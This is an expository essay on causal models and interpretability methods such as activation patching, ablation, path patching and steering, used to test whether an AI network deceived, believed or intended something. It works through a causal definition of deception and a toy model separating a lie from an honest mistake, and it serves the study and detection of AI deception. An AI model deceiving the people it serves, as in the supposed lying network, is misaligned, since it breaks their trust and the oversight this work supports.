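# Direct Intervention on AI Systems as a Test of Causal Models of Belief and Intention

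## Causal models and the conditions that make one apt

A causal model is a mathematical description of how things depend on one another. It consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and equations for how each variable depends on the others. The method goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists now use causal models to predict what a policy or a drug would do, and philosophers use them to work out what it means for one event to cause another.

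Causal models can help define deception, which is roughly causing a false belief on purpose. An accusation of deception is therefore partly a causal claim that the speaker made a statement they did not believe because they wanted the listener to believe it. Applying this accusation to an AI system requires a causal model that represents what the system believed and wanted, and different models can lead to different conclusions about the same episode. Philosophers have proposed conditions that a model must meet before anyone relies on its conclusions, and they call a model that meets them *apt*.

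These conditions come from work on stories about rocks, trains and poisoned coffee, where nobody can rerun the event. But researchers can record a neural network's activations (the numbers it computes at some internal point), overwrite them, and run the network again on the same input. This lets them test some of the conditions by experiment.

### Variables, equations and interventions

A computer scientist and a philosopher, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, explain the machinery with a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not. Let ML be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and F be 1 if the forest burns. If either event is enough to start the fire, the equation for F is

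F = max(L, ML).

If the fire needs both, the equation is F = min(L, ML) instead. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. The values on the right determine the value on the left but not the reverse, so a fire that starts in some other way does not make lightning strike.

L, ML and F are *endogenous* variables, meaning that the model has an equation for each of them. The model also has an *exogenous* variable, U, whose value comes from outside the model. U has four possible values, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), where the first number fixes L and the second fixes ML. U covers whatever the modeller does not want to explain, including the weather, the arsonist's motives, the dryness of the wood and the oxygen in the air. Many authors leave out U and treat L and ML as exogenous, which makes no difference here.

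An *intervention* *sets* a variable by replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. Suppose that lightning has struck and the arsonist has dropped the match, so L, ML and F are all 1. If we set ML to 0, F is still 1 because of the lightning. If we set both L and ML to 0, F becomes 0. If we set F to 0, L and ML stay at 1, because neither depends on F in the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes setting a variable as "breaking the arrows" that point into it. The philosopher James Woodward treats a real-world intervention as itself a causal process, one that does not depend on anything else the model represents.

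The equation F = max(L, ML) holds even on days when nothing burns, so it doesn't by itself identify what caused a particular fire. An *actual cause* is an event that brought about an outcome on a particular occasion, and identifying one requires a rule in addition to the model. The obvious rule is the lawyer's "but for" test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. When lightning strikes and a match is also lit, the test counts neither as a cause, because either one alone would have burned the forest.

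Most current rules repair this by holding other variables fixed. Jenn McDonald's two-part survey, *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, gives the common form. X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if both occurred and a chain of dependence from X to Y passes a test. The test is that, under some setting of the variables off the chain, Y keeps its value when X = x and changes when X takes some other value. Rules differ in which settings they allow. A common restriction is that the setting must leave the variables on the chain at their actual values. With ML held at 0, the forest burns if lightning strikes and not otherwise, so the lightning is an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match.

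### What the modeller chooses and what the world fixes

In Halpern and Hitchcock's account, the modeller chooses the variables, and the world then determines the equations, because the equations describe what would happen under interventions. Anyone can in principle check the equations, but there is no similar check on the choice of variables. An engineer may attribute a serious traffic accident to the design of the road, a sociologist to the pub nearby and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup, even if all three agree on the equations.

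The choice can reverse a verdict. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, each with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and the bottle shatters. A model with variables for Suzy's throw (ST), Billy's throw (BT) and the shattering (BS) has the equation BS = max(ST, BT). That is the forest fire again, so both throws count as causes. Most people think that only Suzy's throw was one. To get that answer, Halpern and Hitchcock add a variable for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle (SH) and another for Billy's (BH):

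- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

Suzy's throw is still a cause, but Billy's no longer is. For the shattering to depend on his throw, Suzy's rock would have to miss. Billy's rock would then hit, which it actually did not, and the rule forbids changing the chain in that way. Neither model contradicts the story, but the smaller one has no variable whose value depends on whose rock hit. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that such a model cannot settle which throw was the cause.

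### A causal definition of deception

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply causal models to deception directly, using definitions from earlier work by Ward and others. On their definition, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition when three things hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
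3. S does not believe the proposition.

One example is a small war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only S observes which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gains 2 if it is not attacked, and 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. S's best policy is always to defend, and T's best reply is to attack only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 by defending, because T doesn't attack. If it retreated, it would reveal that it is weak, be attacked, and get only 1. So when S is weak, T doesn't attack because it falsely believes that S is strong.

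In this definition, belief and intention are both defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it is false. An agent intends an outcome, roughly, if the outcome is its reason for preferring one policy to another, so that it would not mind switching if the outcome were guaranteed. A weak S intends that T not attack, because S would rather retreat if T were certain not to attack.

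This is attractive because nobody has to look inside the agent. In games this small, a program can check every possible setting for deception. But S observes its type and defends either way, so by the definition it has no belief about its own type. The third clause comes out true for that reason, not because S knows that it is weak.

Suppose the game is changed so that S observes its type through an instrument that is occasionally wrong, and a weak S gets the reading "strong". If S has no other evidence, it has made a mistake. But its policy and T's false belief are the same as before, and S still does not count as believing it is strong under the behavioural test, so the mistake meets the definition of deception. To distinguish mistakes from deception, a model needs a variable for what S took to be true, and the value of that variable cannot be inferred from S's behaviour in this game.

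### A toy model of a lie

Take a network that has told a listener something false, which the listener now believes. Three variables describe the network's side of the episode:

- B is the network's estimate of whether the claim is true: 1 if it rates the claim true, 0 otherwise.
- I is an aim that the listener believe the claim: 1 if the network has that aim, 0 if not.
- A is the assertion: 1 if the network asserts the claim, 0 if not.

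Suppose that the network asserts a claim exactly when it aims for the listener to believe it. Suppose also that it has this aim whenever it rates the claim true, and whenever some outside incentive G gives it a reason to want the claim believed. With B and G exogenous, the equations are

I = max(B, G) and A = I.

Three different histories now lead to the same false statement.

| Case | B | G | I | A | A if someone sets B to 0 |
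|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest mistake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistake with a motive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A smaller model with only I and A has the single equation A = I, and both variables are 1 in every row. Setting I to 0 removes the assertion in every row. Everything this model implies about the episode is true, but it describes a lie and a mistake in the same way, so no definition of deception applied to it can distinguish them. Adding B separates the two cases, as the variables for the two rocks hitting the bottle separated Suzy's throw from Billy's.

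The last column shows that the lie and the mistake with a motive respond identically when someone sets B to 0. They differ in the value B had beforehand. The network in the bottom row would have lied if it had needed to, but on this occasion it believed what it said. To establish deception, experimenters therefore need evidence about both how the network responds to interventions and what state it was actually in.

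In the toy model, B is the network's belief by stipulation. In a real network, someone has to propose that a certain part or direction of the activations plays the role of B, and the proposal may be wrong. A developer defending its product and a user who feels cheated could each present a model with true equations, and they would still need some way to argue about the variables.

### The conditions

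A causal model is apt if it is suitable for deciding what caused what. A set of equations is not apt on its own. McDonald treats aptness as a relation between a model, an interpretation and a situation, relative to a purpose. The *interpretation* says what each value of each variable stands for in the world. For example, ML = 1 might stand for "the arsonist drops a lit match". If two researchers use the same equations but identify B with different activations, they have different interpreted models, and one may be apt while the other is not.

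The effect of counting a bad model as apt depends on how a theory combines the results of apt models. Many philosophers hold that one event caused another if at least one apt model has that result. If the conditions for aptness are too loose, a single bad model is then enough to make the theory count something as a cause when it wasn't one. Others require every apt model to have that result, in which case a single bad model is enough to rule out a real cause.

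The survey finds four conditions that everyone accepts.

- *Accuracy*: the exogenous variables have the values that actually occurred, and the dependencies in the equations really hold. McDonald also counts the next three conditions as part of accuracy.
- *Exclusivity*: no two values of one variable can hold at once. A single variable with the values "rates the claim true" and "wants it believed" would fail, since a sincere speaker does both.
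- *Exhaustivity*: the values of a variable leave out no possible alternative. B passes because 0 covers having no opinion. If 0 meant "rates the claim false", B would have no value for a network with no view on the matter.
- *Distinctness*: different variables stand for things that are logically, conceptually and otherwise metaphysically independent of each other. Halpern and Hitchcock's example of a failure is a pair of variables for saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly. Defining I as "asserting the claim in order to be believed" would repeat the fault, because I could not then be 1 while A was 0.

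The other seven are disputed, some as to their content and some as to whether they belong on the list at all.

- *Independent manipulability*: every combination of values across the variables is possible, for example B = 0 together with I = 1. This seems to follow from distinctness, provided that both conditions use the same notion of what is possible, though at least one philosopher has defended a weaker principle.
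- *Serious possibilities*: the model represents only alternatives that deserve to be considered. The controversy is over who or what decides that.
- *Naturalness*: the values stand for reasonably natural or intrinsic properties, and not for contrivances such as "being such that Socrates died in Athens". A strict version rules out too much, since becoming a widow is not an intrinsic property and can certainly make someone sad.
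- *Proportionality*: a cause is enough for its effect and carries no needless detail. If the assertion depends only on whether the estimate exceeds one half, a variable that records the estimate to six decimal places is too fine. Philosophers mostly use this condition to judge explanations, and hardly anyone has applied it to causation itself.
- *Stability*: verdicts do not flip when someone merely adds or removes variables. The three-variable model of Suzy and Billy fails. Many authors want stability, but few think it can stand alone, and they would rather derive it from some other condition.
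- *Inclusion of mediating variables*: the model contains every variable that lies on one route between two others while a second route bypasses it. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, argues that such partial mediators must go in, whereas a variable that carries the whole dependence can safely stay out. In the toy model I carries all of B's influence on A. If the estimate also affected the assertion directly, I would be a partial mediator.
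- *Normality*: a ranking of states as more or less usual or proper limits which alternatives count. A man who leaves work at his regular time and meets unusually bad traffic is late because of the traffic, not because he failed to leave ten minutes earlier. Many authors build such a ranking into their rule for finding causes, and several others, McDonald among them, think that the right conditions on variables make it unnecessary.

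Even the four accepted conditions are less settled than the agreement on them suggests, because exclusivity, exhaustivity and distinctness depend on what could have happened, and the facts of a case do not always determine that. For example, "the left track is occupied" and "the right track is occupied" exclude each other if only one train could be on the line, but not if there could have been a second. McDonald concludes in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* that a model is accurate only relative to a specification of such background possibilities.

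There may also be no complete set of principles. McDonald allows for this but thinks it is too early to give up. Halpern and Hitchcock expect their guidelines to give people grounds for defending and attacking models, not to single out one correct model. Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, takes a more practical approach and would justify variables by the limits of the measurements, data and modelling techniques available to researchers. Those limits are unusually loose for neural networks, because anyone with access to a network's internals can measure every activation and change any of them.

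Of the eleven conditions, accuracy looks the most promising to check with such access, at least as regards the equations. One can overwrite the activations proposed as B and see whether I and A respond as the model predicts. To test independent manipulability, one can try to produce each combination of values in turn. To look for a route that bypasses I, one can hold I fixed, vary B and see whether the assertion changes. To test stability, one can add a variable and see whether the verdict changes. Serious possibility and normality are harder to check this way, because overwriting an activation shows what the network would have done in some other state, whether or not that state was a reasonable one to compare with.

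## Intervening on a mental state, and how patching and ablation do it

In the toy model of a lie, setting B to 0 means rewriting one equation. In a person or a real network, something has to cause the change, and it may affect more than the belief. Suppose an experimenter lowers a speaker's confidence in a claim, and the speaker stops asserting it. The speaker may have stopped because of the lost confidence, but may also have begun to suspect a test.

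### Ideal interventions

Woodward's definition of an *ideal intervention* excludes confusions of this kind. It always concerns two variables, X and Y, and the question of whether X affects Y. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, gives it as three conditions:

- *Sole control*: the intervention fixes the value of X by itself, so X stops depending on its usual causes.
- *No side route*: the intervention does not cause Y by any path that bypasses X.
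- *Independence*: the intervention is statistically independent of every other cause of Y that acts by a path bypassing X.

When all three hold, any difference in Y between one setting of X and another is the effect of X on Y.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives examples of how an intervention can fail to isolate a cause's effect. Falling air pressure moves a barometer needle and also brings a storm. If an experimenter sets the needle with a randomising device, it no longer predicts storms, which is the right result because needles don't cause storms. But if she sets the needle to match the air pressure, it still predicts storms, even though she alone controls it, because her setting isn't independent of the storm's cause. In a drug trial, giving patients a pill may help them recover because they expect to, even if the drug does nothing. Giving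 the pill could still be an ideal intervention for a different question, such as whether the drug reaches the bloodstream, because patients' expectations don't affect that.

An ideal intervention only has to be conceivable. We can use Newton's theory to work out how the tides would change if the moon were twice as far away, though nobody can move the moon. Similarly, "she would not have said it if she had thought it false" can have a definite meaning even when no experiment could check it, as is often the case with people.

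### Why people are hard to intervene on

Suppose we want to know whether a man would still assert a claim if he thought it false. Trying to persuade him that it is false doesn't give us sole control over his belief, which still depends on everything else he knows, so he may remain unconvinced or only half convinced. He would also learn from the attempt that somebody cares about the claim and may check what he says, which could keep him from asserting it whatever he believes. Telling him to suppose that the claim is false is no better, because it changes what he thinks we want from him.

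Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, calls an intervention *soft* if it influences a variable without completely fixing its value, and *fat-handed* if it changes several variables at once. He argues that interventions on psychological variables typically have both faults.

Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, apply this to research on ego depletion, the supposed tendency of people to do worse at a task requiring self-control after an earlier task has used some of it up. In a typical experiment, participants first resist eating cookies and then attempt a difficult puzzle. If they do badly at the puzzle, they may have run down a limited store of self-control. But resisting the cookies might also make them angry or less motivated, and either could explain the result. The experimenters can't easily tell which of these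 states changed, because they measure them through questionnaires and behaviour. The effect itself is in doubt, since a replication across many laboratories found an overall difference of only 0.04 standard deviations. Even a large and reliable effect would not show whether self-control was the cause.

Eronen and Bringmann point out that properly testing the effects of giving people a drug, or showing them a picture, is in principle no harder in psychology than in other fields. The difficulty begins when we use the drug to set a mental state and want to know that state's effects. A sedative that calms a nervous speaker also makes them drowsy, so a change in what they say does not show what calmness alone would have done.

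The requirement of sole control also faces an objection of principle. A person's belief normally depends on their evidence, and sole control requires cutting that dependence. The philosopher John Campbell has argued that Woodward's account needs amending for psychology because of what this "surgical" requirement implies, as Kaiserman (2018) reports in *Interventionism and mental surgery*. A state that no longer responds to any evidence may no longer be a belief. The same worry applies to networks, where this dependence is easy to cut.

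Brain stimulation avoids some of the practical trouble, because an electrode or magnetic coil acts on the tissue directly and the experimenter doesn't have to supply a reason or an instruction. But it gives the experimenter no way to insert a particular belief. The brain has around 87 billion neurons, and one neuron may connect to as many as 100,000 others (Eronen, 2024, *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*). A pulse reaches many neurons at once, and nobody knows which would have to change, or how, for a person to give up one belief and keep the rest. The person may also feel the pulse. Stimulation can therefore give evidence that a brain region matters for a task, but it is very fat-handed with respect to any single belief.

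### What a network changes

A neural network is a long calculation, and researchers who have its files can stop it anywhere, read the numbers and replace them. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast networks with brains, economies and the weather, writing that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's smallest variables "with perfect precision and accuracy".

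*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a small network as a causal model in the sense used so far. The input X is exogenous, and the equations are

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂),

where H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two successive layers and Y is the output. Suppose that we overwrite H₂ with a value of our choosing. The result of f₂ then no longer matters, which gives us sole control. Nothing except H₂ has changed, so there is no side route to Y. The input is the same as before, so no other cause of Y varies along with our choice. As an intervention on H₂ with respect to Y, this is ideal.

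The equations contain no randomness, so the same input and the same intervention give the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Chatbots answer the same question in different ways because a separate step draws each word at random from the probabilities the network computes. Experimenters can skip that step and look at the probabilities directly.

A network also keeps nothing from an earlier run unless someone puts it into the next input, so researchers can compare one run with an otherwise identical run in which a single activation differs. A person who has answered a question remembers it the next time, so psychologists usually compare different people and rely on random assignment to even out the other causes between the groups, which gives them an average effect. Comparing runs of a network is especially useful for deciding what caused what on a particular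 occasion, because the comparison concerns that occasion rather than an average. To replay a real episode, researchers need the exact version of the network and the complete text it had received, including its own earlier output.

### Activation patching, step by step

In *activation patching*, the replacement value comes from the same network's run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the network handles the landmark, one would proceed as follows.

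1. Choose a second input that differs in the relevant respect, here "The Louvre is in". The original is the *clean* input and the second the *corrupted* one, though there is nothing wrong with it.
2. Run the network on the clean input and store its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted input and record the output, as a baseline.
4. Run it on the corrupted input again. At one chosen place, such as the output of a certain layer at a certain word, overwrite the activation with the stored clean one, and let the network compute everything after that point as usual.
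5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean output.
6. Repeat for other places.

The measurement in step 5 usually relies on *logits*, the raw scores that the network gives to each possible next word before it turns them into probabilities. Let m be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". A common way to normalise the effect of a patch is

E = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted).

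E is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. Here are some invented numbers, with patches at three places in the network:

| Run | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | m | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 9 | 12 | −3 | 0 |
| Patched at place 1 | 12 | 9.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Patched at place 2 | 9 | 12.7 | −3.7 | −0.1 |
| Patched at place 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.43 |

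The patch at place 1 closes 5.6 of the 7 points between the two runs, so E = 0.8. The patch at place 2 moves the output slightly the wrong way, which makes E negative, and a patch that overshot would make E greater than 1. E is therefore not strictly a percentage, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, warns that values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

The patch at place 3 lowered the logit of "Rome" from 9 to 5. It only damaged the network until the two cities had equal logits, yet the logit difference makes place 3 look moderately important. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as a weakness of logit differences and recommend checking the separate logits too. They still trust the difference more than the alternatives, because it is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally. Probabilities can also mislead, because adding 2 to a logit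 may raise a word's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

A patch can only reveal parts of the network that respond to the difference between the two inputs, so it misses any part that works identically for both, even a necessary one. If the second input were the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching would find where the network represents the language. If one input asked for the landmark's city and the other for its country, patching would find what determines which fact about the landmark the network retrieves. An experiment on belief therefore depends heavily on its pair of inputs. If one states a true claim in plain words and the other a false claim in odd words, a patch may reveal parts that respond to the wording rather than to whether the claim is true.

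### The two directions of patching

The procedure above puts clean activations into a corrupted run. Researchers call this *denoising*, and it tests whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse, *noising*, puts corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the clean activations they replace were necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that these tests can disagree. In each circuit, two components, P and Q, feed a third, R. Both P and Q are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. R requires both P and Q to be 1 in the first circuit, but only at least one of them in the second.

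| Patch | R = min(P, Q) | R = max(P, Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean P into the corrupted run | min(1, 0) = 0, not restored | max(1, 0) = 1, restored |
| Corrupted P into the clean run | min(0, 1) = 0, lost | max(0, 1) = 1, kept |

When R needs both, only noising reveals that P matters. When either is enough, only denoising does.

These equations have the same form as those for the forest fire. If the clean run is the episode under investigation, noising one component is the "but for" test. It fails here because the other component is enough to produce the result, just as either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire. Denoising P shows what P does while Q is at 0, which is the kind of setting that the usual rules for actual causes allow. The parallel is loose, because a corrupted run may change much besides Q. Still, a researcher who reports only noising may miss a cause that had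 a duplicate, so finding that a component was not necessary does not show that it was not a cause.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar result for an idealised network in which several components carry the same information to a receiver. The effect of patching a component depends on how much its contribution differs between the two runs, whereas the effect of removing it depends on its contribution on a single input. Without further assumptions, the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. Patching any one of these components can flip the decision even though removing any one of them leaves it unchanged.

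Evidence of sufficiency can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The words, the copying component and the neuron are all necessary under noising, but the neuron alone is sufficient under denoising because its clean value already reflects the clean values of everything before it.

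In the extreme case, patching the network's entire final state always restores the clean output but reveals nothing about how the network computed it. So if a patch in a late layer turns a false statement into a true one, it may have changed the network's estimate of the facts, or it may have supplied a finished sentence. To support the claim that an activation plays the role of B, researchers would want to show that it affects the assertion through the later steps in the causal model, and that it also affects other behaviour that depends on the same estimate.

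### Ablation

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution instead of swapping in a chosen alternative. The contribution must still be set to some value, and ablation methods differ in which value they use. Suppose an activation is 5 when the network rates a claim false and 7 when it rates the claim true, and the two cases are equally common.

*Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0. The value 0 has no special meaning here, and the later layers have never received it from this component, so this is not the same as removing the information. *Mean ablation* uses the average over many inputs, which is 6 in the example. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this slightly more principled, though the network never produces 6 either. *Resample ablation* takes the value from a run on another input, so it gives 5 or 7. It is the same as noising if it uses a single, carefully chosen input. With inputs drawn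 at random, it breaks the connection between the activation and the present claim while using only values that the component actually takes.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over zero and mean ablation in most situations. An activation may represent the language, the topic and the truth of a claim at once. Zeroing it disturbs all three, while patching from a well-chosen second input can keep the language and topic the same. Zero ablation remains useful when there is no natural second input. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, offers it for such cases and warns that the resulting states are abnormal by construction.

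Patching can also produce abnormal states, particularly when it replaces only part of an activation, since the new and old parts may never normally occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found abnormal states with three common methods of intervention. Many are harmless because the difference does not affect later layers. But the paper also constructs examples in which an abnormal state activates a normally dormant pathway and still produces the predicted output, so the prediction comes true for the wrong reason. Even when no dormant pathway is involved, the replacement may not be a fair alternative to the original state.

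### Patching single paths

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream that uses the changed activation, which is a problem if we want to know how an estimate of the facts leads to an assertion. In the toy model, B affects A only through the aim I. In a real network, B might also affect A directly, and patching B would change the assertion with or without that direct effect.

*Path patching* separates them. It sends the replacement value to one chosen receiver, while every other component that reads from the same place gets the original value. Researchers can let I receive a changed B while A's direct input from B stays the same, or the reverse.

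Suppose that the strength of the assertion is 3I + B, and that I always equals B. Raising B from 0 to 1 raises the strength from 0 to 4. If B changes only in the equation for I, then I becomes 1, the direct contribution stays at 0, and the strength is 3. If B changes only in its direct contribution to the assertion, the strength is 1. So three of the four points come through the aim, I, and one comes directly from B. The two effects add up to the total because the equation is a sum, but they may not in a real network, where the two routes can interact. Geiger and colleagues give general definitions of total, direct and indirect effects for such cases, using patching.

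### Steering

*Steering* adds a vector to an activation instead of replacing it:

h_new = h + αv.

Here h is the original activation, v is a direction in activation space, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Researchers often obtain v by averaging the activations on each of two sets of inputs, such as honest and dishonest replies, and subtracting one average from the other.

Patching sets an activation to a chosen value, whereas steering adds to the value already there. If two runs have the values −1 and 2 along some direction, patching in a 2 leaves both at 2, but steering by 3 turns them into 2 and 5. The steered activation still depends on its usual causes, so steering does not have sole control over it. Geiger and colleagues call patching a *hard* intervention, which replaces an equation with a constant, and steering a *soft* one, which replaces it with another equation. A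 soft intervention can still be informative. Dong points out that economists and others routinely learn about causes from interventions that leave the usual influences in place, as long as they know how to interpret the results.

Steering is convenient for pushing a network towards a behaviour across many inputs. It is less suited to finding out what a belief did on one occasion, since the push may take the activation well beyond any value that a belief would have given it. If the network starts to lie when α is large, that shows the added vector can cause lying, but not that the network has a state of its own along v that does so.

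### Exact on activations, ambiguous about belief

Most of the difficulties of experimenting on people disappear when the variable of interest is an activation, because researchers know exactly what they changed and can verify that they changed nothing else at that point in the network. But an accusation of deception concerns what the network believed, and researchers can change an activation exactly without knowing clearly how that affected a belief.

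One reason is that an activation may carry information about more than the belief. In the toy model's case of a mistake with a motive, B and G are both 1, so setting B to 0 should leave the assertion in place. Suppose researchers patch in activations from a conversation that involved a false claim and no incentive, and these activations carry information about both B and G. The patch then sets both to 0, and the assertion disappears. The patch is an ideal intervention on the activations but a fat-handed one on B, because it also changes G. The researchers would wrongly conclude that the network had no motive to assert the claim apart from believing it.

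However, some things that change along with B are not side routes. If the belief consists in a pattern of activations, one changes the belief by changing the pattern. Dong notes that Woodward revised the no-side-route condition so that a path through the lower-level states that make up X does not count against an intervention on X. The condition still fails in the example because the information about the incentive is not part of the belief about the claim.

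The other reason is that one value of a belief variable may correspond to several different patterns, as with total cholesterol. Its two main components are low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. A medium total can consist of a lot of LDL and little HDL, or of medium amounts of both, and these differ in risk. Dong imagines a trial in which diet keeps one group's total cholesterol high and another's at a medium level, and the medium group is 20 per cent less likely to develop heart disease. It would be natural to say that lower total cholesterol reduces the risk, but the risk depends on how much of the total is LDL and how much is HDL.

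As a crude illustration, suppose risk equals LDL minus HDL. A total of 200 made up of 150 LDL and 50 HDL gives a risk of 100, while the same total made up of 110 LDL and 90 HDL gives a risk of 20. Setting the total to 200 therefore has no single effect on risk. A larger trial or perfect control over the total would not solve this, because the problem is the choice of variable. Holding HDL constant would not solve it either, because changing the total would then amount to changing LDL.

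Dong concludes that being ideal and being *well-defined* are different things. On his account, an intervention on X is well-defined for a given study if it meets two requirements:

- The effect of X on Y is itself sufficiently determinate under conceivable ideal interventions on X.
- With the resources available, researchers can work out that effect from the intervention in a reasonably unambiguous way.

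An ideal intervention on total cholesterol is not well-defined for heart disease because it does not meet the first requirement. A soft intervention on some other variable can meet both requirements. Whether an intervention is well-defined also depends on the effect being studied, so total cholesterol might be a good variable for studying a different outcome.

The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose that researchers find two activations, h₁ and h₂, whose sum is usually high for claims that the network rates true, so they define B as 1 when the sum is at least 10. h₁ tracks the evidence for a claim, and h₂ tracks how familiar it is. The network serves as a tutor and tends to avoid repeating common knowledge, so later layers compute the strength of an assertion as h₁ − h₂. A patch from a well-supported but obscure claim might set the pair to (9, 1), giving a strength of 8, while a patch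 from a popular saying with little evidence might set it to (1, 9), giving −8. Both patches are exact and set B to 1, yet two laboratories that used these different source inputs would reach opposite conclusions about what the belief does.

Some researchers in medicine and social science consider setting X to x well-defined only if every way of doing so gives the same distribution of results. According to Dong, differing results can have more than one cause. X may combine different things, as total cholesterol does, or one of the interventions may have affected the results other than through X. For the tutor, the remedy is to use separate variables for evidence and familiarity, while for the patch that also removed the incentive, it is to use a better-matched source input.

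The psychological concept may itself be too coarse. Eronen gives the example of "impaired concentration", which patients use to describe having a blank mind, having intrusive thoughts and drifting off topic. He argues that these are distinct phenomena with different causal relations, so a model with one variable for all of them is incorrect. "The network rates the claim true" could similarly cover a stored fact, an inference from the conversation and an expectation about what people usually say.

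It can be unclear which manipulation a causal claim refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims* discusses the claim that being female causes a person to face discrimination in hiring. This could be about what would happen if the applicant's sex were different, if the employer had a different belief about the applicant's sex, or if the law and custom behind biased hiring changed. "The network said it because it believed it" is similarly ambiguous. One could add evidence to the conversation, overwrite an activation, or retrain the network, and the network might still make the assertion after one of these changes but not after another. Overwriting an activation is the best of the three for testing an accusation about a particular episode, because it leaves the conversation and the network's training unchanged.

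A belief variable still need not be as detailed as the activations. Dong accepts some ambiguity in return for a variable that is simple and covers many cases, and "believes that the claim is true" is useful because it ignores detail. In a network, researchers can measure this ambiguity. Once they have an alignment map, which maps activations to values of B, they can set B to the same value with patches from many different source inputs and see how much the assertion varies.

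## Matching activations to high-level variables

An alignment map is a hypothesis about a network. If researchers match one direction in the activations to B in the toy model of a lie, and another to I, their hypothesis implies a prediction for every patch on either direction and for every combination of patches. A single patch tests only one of these predictions. To test the whole model, they need to define what it takes for all the predictions to be true.

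### Causal abstraction

The usual definition compares two causal models. L is the detailed one, such as the network itself, and H is the simpler one, such as the equations for B, I and A. A map τ translates complete states of L into complete states of H, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is a *causal abstraction* of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

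τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)),

where Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. To get the left side, one intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result. To get the right side, one translates the intervention first and runs the simpler model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base their account of what it is for a network to carry out an algorithm on this condition.

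The condition rules out variables like total cholesterol or B in the tutoring network. Two patches that both set B to 1 had opposite effects on the assertion, so no equation that makes the assertion depend on B alone can match both results.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree exactly under matching interventions without this showing where in the network each high-level variable is located. A stricter relation, *constructive abstraction*, specifies the locations by assigning each variable of H a set of activations that doesn't overlap with any other variable's set. A separate function for each variable computes its value from its set. Some activations may belong to no variable. Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that every such alignment can be built from three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables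 into one, and merging several values of a variable into one.

### A network of thirteen variables

Geiger, Harding and Icard work through a small example based on a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs agree. The pairs agree if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

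A simple circuit solves the task. Let x₁ to x₄ be the four objects, each 0 or 1, and let eq(a, b) be 1 if a and b are equal and 0 if they are not. The circuit is

E₁ = eq(x₁, x₂), E₂ = eq(x₃, x₄), C = eq(E₁, E₂),

where C = 1 means "yes, the pairs agree".

The network has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and one output. Its units apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer is

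h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The second is

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄),

and the output is

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

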